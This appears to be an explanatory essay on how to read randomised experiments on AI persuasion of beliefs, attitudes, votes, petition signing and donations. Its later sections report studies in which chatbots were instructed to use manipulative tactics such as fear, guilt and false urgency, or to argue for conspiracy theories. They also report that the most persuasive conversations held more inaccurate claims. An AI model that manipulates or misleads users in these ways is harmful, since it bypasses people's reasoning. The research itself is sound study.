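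The distortion can reverse a result. Montgomery and colleagues showed 1,234 people a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge in Colorado. Some participants, chosen at random, also read that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Most participants leaned Democratic, and the addition lowered support for keeping Eid in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed Eid close to their own politics, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The mention of Trump made Eid look more conservative, so the people who still placed Eid close to their own politics after reading it were more conservative, on average, than those who did so in the control group.

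This type of mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers selected people by, or adjusted for, something the treatment could have affected. Studies of AI also make this mistake. One experiment in *For Me or Against Me?* tested how people react to unfavourable decisions by an AI or a human. The researchers dropped 116 of the 1,208 participants for failing to summarise the scenario accurately, failing a check on the treatment, or both. The bias may well be small, because they dropped fewer than 10% of participants, but only an analysis that includes everyone could confirm that.

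The temptation to sort people after random assignment is greater with chatbots, because researchers can do it by what happened in the conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment reveals the effect of being assigned to a kind of conversation but not, without further assumptions, the effect of the conversation that took place. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot would presumably have very different conversations, for reasons that also affect their opinions. The same doubt applies to Dolan's report that opinion shifted even among the roughly 30% of writing-assistant users who accepted none of the suggested text. Those people had sorted themselves by their reaction to the suggestions, and they may have differed from the control group from the start.

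One remedy is to check attention before the treatment. Jakesch and colleagues did this and excluded the 8% of people who failed. An earlier check removes the same kinds of people from every group, so in the example above the researcher would compare 60 with 60 and correctly find no effect. The result then applies only to attentive people, and the check cannot test whether they understood the message, because they have not yet seen it. Questions asked beforehand can also change how people respond to the treatment, for example by making them think about it in partisan terms. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off and cites evidence that such effects can last for weeks. An attention check on an unrelated subject should carry less of this risk than questions about the policy itself.

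The other remedy is to analyse everyone who was randomly assigned, whether or not they passed the check. In the example, that means comparing 50 with 50. To estimate the effect on people who understood the message, a researcher can then divide the effect of assignment by the share who understood it, as with exposure. This is valid only if the message has no effect on anyone else, which is doubtful for writing assistants, since people may absorb an idea from a suggestion they barely read.

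Analysing everyone also requires an answer from everyone, and people who quit partway can unbalance the groups just as excluding participants can. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, 5.9% of the chatbot group and 7.3% of the search group dropped out. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the people who left each group could still have differed.

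## Changes in belief and attitude

Most of the evidence that AI can change minds comes from experiments in which researchers ask people for an opinion, have them talk with a chatbot, and ask again. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced this method for conspiracy theories. The researchers had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which offered each person tailored evidence against it, and belief fell by about 20%.

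Researchers have since run enough similar trials to average the results. Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg maintain the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomised trials. Velez and colleagues cite its first release, from November 2026, in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group ends up with a weaker belief than about two-thirds of the control group. Nine trials are unlikely to agree by chance, but any flaw they all share would also affect the average.

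### The standard experiment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities used the same basic method in a much larger study of political opinion, published in *Science* in 2025 and summarised in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with participants in Britain, and it went as follows:

1. **Baseline question.** Participants passed a short writing test. Each then got one issue at random, answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing.
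2. **Random assignment.** Chance decided whether a participant would talk with a model, read a single message written by one, or join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Chance also decided which model people got and which of eight persuasion strategies it had instructions to use.
3. **Treatment.** The model argued for a set position on the issue.
4. **Repeated question.** Participants immediately answered the same three questions again.
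5. **Debrief.** The researchers explained the study to them.

The effect is the difference between the groups' second answers. The first answers make the estimate more precise, because most of the variation in what people think after a conversation was there before it. If the two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, adjusting for the first leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance in the second. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 19%, so the experiment is about as precise as one with five times as many people and no baseline question.

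Studies of persuasion need a control group because people's answers can change for other reasons between the first and second time they are asked. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Canada, where supporters of Mark Carney rated how likely they were to vote. After a conversation with a pro-Carney chatbot, the rating rose by 5.4 points among those who had started below 100% and fell by 1.2 points among those who had started at 100%. Both changes could occur without persuasion, because a rating of 100% can only stay the same or fall, and people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a more typical one the next time. A comparison of Carney supporters randomly assigned to different chatbots found an effect of only 0.45 points, with an interval from −1.75 to 2.65.

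The experiment estimates the average immediate effect of being assigned to a persuasive conversation among people who agreed to take part. It does not show how many people would have such a conversation without being paid. In the review file for Lin and colleagues' draft, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee worried that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than other voters.

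The size of the effect also depends on who takes part. Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. The effect was 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 in their main study.

### Facts that persuade and facts that are true

The AISI study collected 76,977 responses. A correction in February 2026 clarified that these came from fewer people, since some took part in more than one conversation. Repeat participation doesn't bias the estimates, but several answers from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, somewhat unevenly across groups. The main results held when the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

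In the average condition, a conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points on the 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations were also significantly more persuasive than single messages. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

*Information density*, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation, mattered more. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence made models 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive, a bigger gain than from storytelling or appeals to people's moral values. Across all the combinations of model, training and instructions, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect. However, the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. Telling a model to use evidence may also make it sound more confident or write more,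 and the study can't fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of information density.

The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. To check these ratings, two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84. About 81% of all claims were rated more accurate than not, but the share was lower in the most persuasive conditions. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to focus on information and 78% of the time otherwise. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points. Those conversations contained 22 claims on average, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

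This doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model making many claims may run out of solid facts and use weaker ones. The researchers told one model to make things up, and it did not become more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. They found that the models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did.

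### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a bus subsidy may be easier to change than opinions about Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues therefore had people talk with chatbots that supported a candidate in a real election, and asked the participants how they would vote if the election were held that day.

| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Effect on share choosing that candidate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
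|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These numbers are differences between people whose chatbot supported the candidate and people whose chatbot supported the rival, so they combine the effects of both chatbots. In the American experiment, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The other point or so of the difference presumably came from the pro-Trump chatbot reducing Harris's share. A comparison with people who had talked about something unrelated would have given smaller effects, closer to what a campaign would gain if the other side had no chatbot.

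In the American experiment, the chatbots changed which candidate people preferred mainly among supporters of the opposing candidate. Among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, they raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points out of 100. This likelihood also rose among Trzaskowski's supporters in Poland, by 4.4 points, but did not clearly rise among Nawrocki's supporters or those of either Canadian candidate.

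The effects were smaller in the United States, perhaps because Americans already knew the candidates well. It's hard to be sure with only three elections, particularly since the chatbots' instructions also differed between countries.

### Why conversation sometimes adds nothing

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over single messages. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting position in one of four ways. Participants read a generic message, read a message tailored to their traits and beliefs, or had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", meant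 to draw out a person's own reasons for changing position. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them.

On tailoring, this is consistent with the AISI study, where the gain was under a point. The disagreement is about conversation, and there are several possible explanations:

- Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a message moves opinion by 3 points and a conversation is half as persuasive again, the gain is only 1.5 points, which they could easily have missed.
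- They used two highly divisive topics, while AISI used hundreds, many of which people had probably thought little about.
- They used an older model. In the AISI study, two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.
- They checked that all four treatments made similar arguments, so as to isolate the effect of interaction itself. If conversations persuade people mainly by giving them more facts, this would remove most of the advantage.

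The last explanation seems the most interesting, because then both studies could be right. Talking might add little in itself but let a model present more evidence.

### Answers meant to please

Participants will almost certainly notice which position a persuasive chatbot is arguing for. Velez and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and ratings were 1.55 standard deviations higher among those who had the open conversation about basic income than among those who chatted about autumn. Some of those who discussed basic income may have changed their answers to please the researchers. An active control doesn't solve this problem, because a chat about autumn gives people no position to agree with.

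Researchers can estimate how much of a measured change is politeness by varying the quality of the argument while keeping its aim equally obvious. Lin and colleagues did this in Canada by telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. After talking with an ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot, 7.2 percentage points more people chose Poilievre than before. With the version told to avoid facts, the increase was 2.5 points. Even if all of the 2.5 points were politeness, about two-thirds of the larger effect would remain. This assumes that people respond as politely to bad arguments as to good ones, which may be wrong, since a good argument gives them a better excuse to give the desired answer. For Carney, removing the facts made no clear difference.

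*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that warning people about AI persuasion reduced its effect by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. A warning makes the chatbot's aim even plainer, so the effect should not have nearly halved if people were mostly trying to give the answer it argued for. However, people might take a warning as a hint that the researchers want them to resist. Warnings also did not reduce the effect of the slanted autocomplete suggestions described earlier.

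Some participants answer insincerely, either by clicking at random or by claiming to believe a conspiracy theory because it is funny. Random clicking occurs in both groups and mostly reduces the measured effect. If 10% of people answer at random and the conversation moves everyone else by 10 points, the measured effect will be about 9 points. Joke answers are a bigger problem, because someone who claims a belief as a joke and then answers sincerely after arguing with a chatbot is counted as persuaded.

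*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, asked participants to explain their ratings in their own words. When their belief had fallen, participants overwhelmingly credited the facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. This suggests that most took the task seriously, though people are not always right about why they changed their minds. AI conversations have also affected petition signatures and donations, which are harder to fake than ratings because they have real consequences.

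### How long the change lasts

Effects usually shrink after the conversation, but at very different rates. In the tuition experiment, 5 of the original 13 points remained after about a month. About a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after more than a month, according to the same referee. Velez and colleagues also had people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest of these follow-ups. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points, about 15% of its original size, after five to ten months.

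Reductions in conspiracy belief may last longer than changes in political attitudes. Bonnefon and Bago (2024), in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, note that the reduction Costello and colleagues found persisted for at least two months. One possible reason is that voters hear new arguments about candidates every day, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may rarely hear it again.

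Follow-up surveys can overstate or understate how long persuasion lasts. People who return for a second survey may differ from those who don't, and some may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent. But participants have usually been debriefed by then. If the debrief told them that a chatbot had been trying to persuade them, the follow-up measures only the change that survived this knowledge, and covert persuasion might last longer.

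An effect that mostly disappears within six months is of little use to an election campaign if the conversation takes place six months before the vote, but the full effect could remain if it takes place the day before.

### Points on a scale and people who change sides

Average support on a 100-point scale can rise without anyone changing sides. Suppose 100 people oppose a policy and all rate it 20. If they all move to 26, the average rises by 6 points and they all still oppose it. If ten move to 80 and the rest stay at 20, the average also rises by 6 points, but ten people now support the policy.

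A large average shift in belief can still leave someone on the same side of the question. In AISI's most persuasive conversations, people who had initially disagreed moved by 26.5 points on average, which would take someone from 20 to 46.5, just short of the midpoint. A 20% fall in a conspiracy belief would take someone from 80 to 64, leaving them still more inclined to believe the theory than not. The average can also include people who did not move at all. Among participants in *Just the Facts* whose explanations the researchers coded, 584 had lowered their belief and 474 had not.

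Another referee of the election study made this objection, noting that moving from 100 to 98 is a very small concession and asking how many people had crossed the midpoint. The vote-choice effects in the table partly answer this, because they change only when a voter names a different choice. But a new Harris voter may not have been a Trump voter before. In the American experiment, the increase was about as large among people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate as among supporters of the rival, so some of the new votes probably came from people who had leaned towards the candidate but had been undecided or had not planned to vote. To count converts, researchers would have to report how many people moved from each answer to each of the others. The vote-choice analyses were also exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than those planned in advance.

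### Belief, attitude and accuracy

Costello and colleagues measured belief in conspiracy theories, while studies by AISI and by Argyle and colleagues measured attitudes to policies. A fall of 0.45 standard deviations in such a belief is not evidence of how far an attitude to a policy would move.

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues measured belief in an antisemitic conspiracy theory and attitudes towards Jews as separate outcomes in an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed the theory. Talking with Claude substantially reduced belief, but that result alone could not have shown that anyone felt less hostile. One attitude can also change without another. Argyle and colleagues moved people closer to their opponents' position on immigration or schools, but this did not consistently make them see the opposing view as reasonable or deserving of respect.

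A change in belief or attitude does not mean that people have become better informed. Reducing belief in a conspiracy theory makes people's beliefs more accurate only if the theory is false. In experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, chatbots instructed to argue for it substantially increased belief in it, and participants rated these chatbots as more informative than the ones that argued against it.

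Checking the accuracy of a chatbot's claims doesn't show how accurate people's beliefs are afterwards. For example, a voter might think a bus scheme will cost £10 million, when the true cost is £5 million. If a chatbot falsely says £2 million and the voter believes it, the false claim has reduced the voter's error from £5 million to £3 million. AISI's fact-checking assessed what the models wrote, so a factual quiz would be needed to show whether participants ended up knowing more or less.

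### Language models in place of voters

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some developers test persuasion on other language models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed 18 models for dangerous capabilities, defines persuasion as causing significant shifts in "human or model opinions". It includes a test in which language models play the voters. The lab placed most of the models in its "yellow zone" for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards, citing their influence on humans, but a test on simulated voters cannot support that claim.

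To simulate a voter, a researcher typically describes a person to a model, such as a 52-year-old nurse who leans conservative, and asks how this person would vote. The researcher then adds the persuading model's arguments to the text and asks again. Because no real voters take part, a different answer shows only that the added text changed the model's output, not that a real nurse would have changed their mind.

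Tests on simulated voters could overstate or understate how much a conversation would persuade people. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, which may make a simulated voter change its answer more easily than a person would. On other questions, training may have fixed the model's answer so firmly that no argument changes it. The test also can't measure how long an effect would last, because a simulated voter doesn't go through a month of ordinary life in which it could forget the conversation or hear the other side. Running the test 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of how one model responds to another, but doesn't show how far that differs from how people respond.

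Simulations are useful for studying what a model writes. Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations to see how often their chatbot would bring up basic income, which required no simulated opinions. Simulated voters might also help researchers choose which arguments to test on people, if their responses had already predicted human responses on issues and models that the researchers had not used to tune the simulation. Evidence that anyone changed their mind would still have to come from the experiment with people.

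## Changes in behaviour

People can change their answer to a survey question without acting differently. Researchers therefore have to observe actions to find out whether AI persuasion changes behaviour, and some actions are much better evidence than others.

### From intentions to official records

The usual measures run roughly as follows, from the weakest evidence of changed behaviour to the strongest:

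1. *A stated intention.* Someone says how they would vote or what they would buy. The vote-choice effects in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments are of this kind. So are the 1-point and 21-point shifts that Velez and colleagues report, since they counted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum.
2. *A click.* The person did something, but perhaps out of curiosity or by accident.
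3. *A costless pledge.* Someone signs an anonymous petition or agrees to talk to an adviser. Nobody will hold them to it.
4. *A signature with a name and email address.* The signer publicly backs a cause and lets an organisation contact them, though they could give a false name or an address they never check.
5. *Money given up.* The person ends up with less than they could have had. In experiments this is usually a pound or so that the researchers promised them as a bonus, which people may part with more easily than their savings.
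6. *An official record.* American states record who voted in each election, so researchers can check turnout without taking anyone's word for it. The records don't show whom people voted for.

None of the AI experiments below reaches the last step. A null result on a measure that requires people to give something up does not necessarily mean that their beliefs stayed the same. Someone may be fully convinced that a charity does good work and still keep a pound they could have donated because they need it.

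### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each experiment used eight petitions, six of which appeared in both. Their topics included nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of pigs.

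Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it, then chatted with a language model for about seven minutes. About four-fifths of them talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, an active control group, discussed something neutral, such as recycling. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Anyone who said yes had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

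In the first experiment, run in September 2025 with 8,000 participants, a persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, run in March 2026 with 9,950, it raised signing by 19.7 points. Two of the four models in the second experiment were newer, two of the petitions were different, and the models had a new set of instructions meant to get people to act. Models told to concentrate on facts about the issue raised signing by about 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so the new instructions probably don't explain the whole increase.

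The effects on money were smaller. Participants in the first experiment had a bonus of 50p to £4 and could give any part of it to the petition's organisation. Those who had the persuasive conversation gave about 8p more on average, or 12p when the bonus was £2 or £4. Participants could also raise 3p for the organisation each time they clicked on the screen, up to 100 times. The conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

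Participants could also redirect the money to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The persuasive conversation raised the share who left it with the original organisation by 11.3 percentage points. In the second experiment, participants chose where to send 25p, and the share choosing the petition's organisation rose by 6.1 points. Choosing where a donation goes costs participants nothing, so these two results are weaker evidence than the 8p that people gave out of their own bonus.

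The control group did not discuss the petition, so the measured effect on signing includes both the effect of the chatbot's arguments and the effect of being asked to sign. A comparison group whose chatbot asked them to sign without giving reasons would isolate the effect of the request. Some people may also have signed to please the researchers, although the prospect of campaign emails probably discouraged this.

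Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the effects in their own study were similar to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing. But canvassers have to find people willing to stop and listen, while the participants in this study were paid for their attention.

### Do the most persuasive conversations produce the most signatures?

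If the chatbots that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most, researchers could measure attitudes, which is cheap, and infer which chatbots would be best at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in two experiments. The first combined five models with three types of instruction to make 15 conditions. For each condition, the researchers estimated the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects across conditions was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. They concluded that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

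Thousands of people took part, but each correlation rests on only 15 or eight points. The standard 95% interval for a correlation $r$ calculated from $n$ points is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{artanh}$ stretches the scale so that an ordinary margin of error applies, and $\tanh$ converts the result back. The intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Neither experiment found a correlation, but they can't rule out a substantial one. If the true correlation were 0.5, attitude studies would still be a rough but useful guide to behaviour.

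The signing effects also varied little between strategies, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers' test for differences in signing gave a value of 22.4, compared with an average of about 7 expected by chance. Roughly a third of the variation in signing effects between strategies is therefore probably noise, which weakens any measured correlation. Even if the true effects on support and signing were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would tend to be no higher than about 0.8.

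A correlation across conditions is also weak evidence about individuals. On average, the conversations raised both support and signing. Within any one condition, the people whose opinions changed most could still have been the most likely to sign.

The results for fact-based persuasion are better evidence that attitudes and behaviour respond differently. Earlier studies had found that conversations packed with facts change attitudes most. In the first petition experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points respectively. In the second experiment, facts about the issue increased support the most and signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the other strategies. Each strategy had around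 1,000 randomly assigned participants, and sampling error alone would usually produce a gap smaller than 4 points.

Participants also rated how much they had learned. In the first experiment, conditions with higher ratings had larger effects on support, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation with effects on signing was −0.15. The formula above gives intervals of about 0.65 to 0.96 for support and −0.6 to 0.4 for signing. These don't overlap, so the small number of conditions is unlikely to explain the difference.

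Providing information raised signing by 16 points, which is a large effect, so Hackenburg and colleagues go too far in saying that information changes attitudes but not behaviour. Information was somewhat less effective than the alternatives. For example, helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly firm commitments raised it by 20.6. The most effective approach, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the strategies, which also included appeals to emotion and to the regret people might feel if they did nothing.

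One likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Support rose mainly among participants who had not previously supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Political scientists use "mobilisation" for getting people to act on an opinion they already hold. They distinguish it from persuasion, which changes opinions but may add no signatures if it only moves opponents to a neutral position. The analysis was exploratory, but the researchers grouped participants by support measured before the conversation, which avoids the bias that comes from grouping people by something the treatment could have changed.

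### Fundraising against professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a fundraising contest as part of the study in which they followed people's opinions for up to ten months. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their opponent was Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers instructed it to use one of the eight strategies from the petition study, explaining what individual donations achieve.

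In one experiment, 2,888 participants were randomly assigned to chat by text with Claude, with a canvasser, or with an AI about a non-political topic. They were not told whether their partner was human. Afterwards, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Compared with the control group, people who had talked with Claude gave 21.3p more on average (interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6p more (interval 1.5p to 11.6p). Claude therefore raised over three times as much additional money. The 14.7p gap is fairly precise, but the ratio isn't, because it divides by the canvassers' small and uncertain effect. With the gap fixed at 14.7p, the ratio would be about 2.3 if the canvassers' true effect were 11.6p, and nearly 11 if it were 1.5p.

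"Three times as much" also refers to the increase over the control group, not to total donations. If the control group gave 30p each, Claude's group would have given about 51p each, which is 1.4 times the roughly 37p each from the canvassers' group.

The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9p higher. The difference in average gift is a less reliable measure of Claude's effect because it compares only donors, and the conversation influenced who donated. If Claude persuaded some reluctant people to give just a few pence, their gifts lowered its average, and the 12.9p understates how much more the other donors gave.

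The researchers also disabled pasting so that canvassers could not use AI-written text, and they did not let canvassers type while waiting for a reply. The result shows that Claude was better than the canvassers at raising small sums from strangers in a text chat, but this may not be true on a doorstep.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. A fading effect matters less for donations than for opinions, because the charity keeps the money from the first round. But the result gives little reason to expect that these people would become regular donors.

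### Changed beliefs without changed actions

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both beliefs and actions across three domains. The researchers, from Google and Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100 on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which argued for one side and had the same kind of hidden goal in every conversation. With half of these people, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Its instructions for the other half didn't mention such tactics and included a rule against deceiving anyone.

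After a second rating, participants could take one free action and another that used some of their bonus. They learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were invented. The table compares the group whose chatbot had instructions to manipulate with the group that read cards. An asterisk means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Domain | Switched to the promoted side (chatbot, cards) | Costless action (chatbot, cards) | Action with money (chatbot, cards) |
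|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49%, 31% | Signed an anonymous petition: 40%, 34% | Donated: 15%, 12%* |
| Finance | 65%, 35% | Asked to see an adviser: 20%, 17%* | Invested the bonus: 62%, 52% |
| Health | 55%, 46% | Asked to see an adviser: 21%, 20%* | Paid for a trial: 11%, 10%* |

In all three domains, more people switched sides after talking with the chatbot than after reading cards. In health, neither action clearly changed. In public policy, signing increased, but donations did not clearly increase. In finance, people invested more of their bonuses but did not clearly seek more advice.

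The actions may still have been affected. In public policy, the interval for donations includes both no increase and a rise from 12% to nearly 18%. The columns also cover different people, since only people who started on the other side could switch, while everyone could take the actions.

The health measure also misses switches between supplements, because it counted people who paid for a trial of whichever supplement they finally preferred. If a chatbot persuaded someone to buy supplement B instead of supplement A, the number of buyers would stay the same. The finance measure likewise counted people who invested in their final strategy, whatever it was. Only the public policy measures counted actions on the side that the chatbot or the cards had promoted. There, participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so anyone who was persuaded was automatically offered the petition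 for the promoted side. This may account for some of the increase in signing.

### Ratios against a comparison group that read cards

Akbulut and colleagues report most results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't. In finance, among people who started out neutral or leaning towards the promoted fund, 49% of those who talked with the manipulative chatbot moved at least halfway from their starting point to full support, compared with 17% of those who read cards. The odds are about 0.96 and 0.20, so the odds ratio is 4.76, although 49% is only about 2.9 times 17%.

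The ratios also measure the chatbot's effect relative to the cards, not relative to no message. The cards were themselves persuasive, and nearly a third of the people shown cards opposing their position on public policy switched sides. A low ratio can therefore result from a weak chatbot or from strong cards.

In health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened the beliefs of 50% of people who were neutral or already leaned its way, compared with 58% for the cards, an odds ratio of 0.73. This is a comparison with the cards, so it doesn't show that the chatbot put people off the supplement. The health cards contained reviews from supposed users and changed beliefs more often than the cards in the other two domains, which may explain part of the gap. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which may have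 contributed too.

On health and public policy, participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to take the actions, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. These comparisons combine all the conditions within each country, so they may reflect differences in how readily people agree to sign or pay rather than in the chatbot's influence.

### Manipulative tactics and their results

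Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its *propensity*) from how much it changes people's beliefs and actions (its *efficacy*). They regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it tries to bypass a person's ability to reason. But they note that the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Counting tactics can't show whether a model has caused such harm.

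A language model checked Gemini's responses in the public policy experiments for eight *manipulative cues*, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The share of responses with at least one cue, a measure of Gemini's propensity to manipulate, was 30.3% when Gemini was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not.

The manipulative chatbot and the other chatbot had similar results, with no statistically significant differences. Among people who started on the other side, 49% switched after using the manipulative chatbot and 46% after using the other one. About 40% and 39% signed the petition, respectively, and 15% of each group donated. The manipulative chatbot gave more than three times as many manipulative responses but was not clearly more effective. In finance and health, instructions to manipulate increased some changes in belief, but not in actions.

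Several things could explain this. Both chatbots argued for one side, and ordinary arguments may have done most of the work. The difference in exposure was also smaller than the two percentages suggest. If cues were spread evenly over five responses, about 84% of people with the manipulative chatbot would have met at least one, but so would 37% of people with the other chatbot. (In reality, cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures.)

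Some cues may also backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. But the cues were not randomly assigned to conversations. A chatbot might appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure without causing it. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so a few could be due to chance.

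Finally, it is hard to say exactly what counts as a cue. The labels from the model that checked for cues matched those of experts about 95% of the time on a set of clear examples, but matched those of ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Such errors make any real link between cues and outcomes harder to detect. To measure the effect of an appeal to guilt, researchers would have to randomly assign which people receive one and keep the rest of the argument the same.

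## When users choose their own conversations

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided who would talk with a chatbot and what they would talk about. In ordinary life, people decide both for themselves. The psychologist Carl Hovland explained in 1959 why this can change the result. Experimenters often found that a single message changed the opinions of a third or more of their audience, while surveys during election campaigns found that hardly anyone had changed sides. In a study of the 1940 American presidential race, about 5% had. Hovland argued that both findings could be right. An experimenter gives the message to everyone in the room, including people who would never have sought it out, whereas a real campaign message mostly reaches people who already agree with it. Hovland also noted that experimenters tend to pick topics on which people have no strong views,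 and to measure opinions soon after the message.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a fifth of people like to discuss politics with a chatbot. They have mostly made up their minds, so a persuasive conversation would move them only 2 points on a 100-point scale. The other four-fifths never raise politics, but the same conversation would move them 10 points. An experiment that pays a cross-section of the public to have the conversation will find an average effect of

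$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 10 = 8.4$$

In ordinary use, only the first group has the conversation, so the average effect on the population is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.4$$

The experiment correctly measures what would happen if everybody had the conversation, but that effect is 21 times the effect of ordinary use. Fewer people have the conversation in ordinary use, which explains only a factor of five. The remaining factor of about four comes from which people choose to have it.

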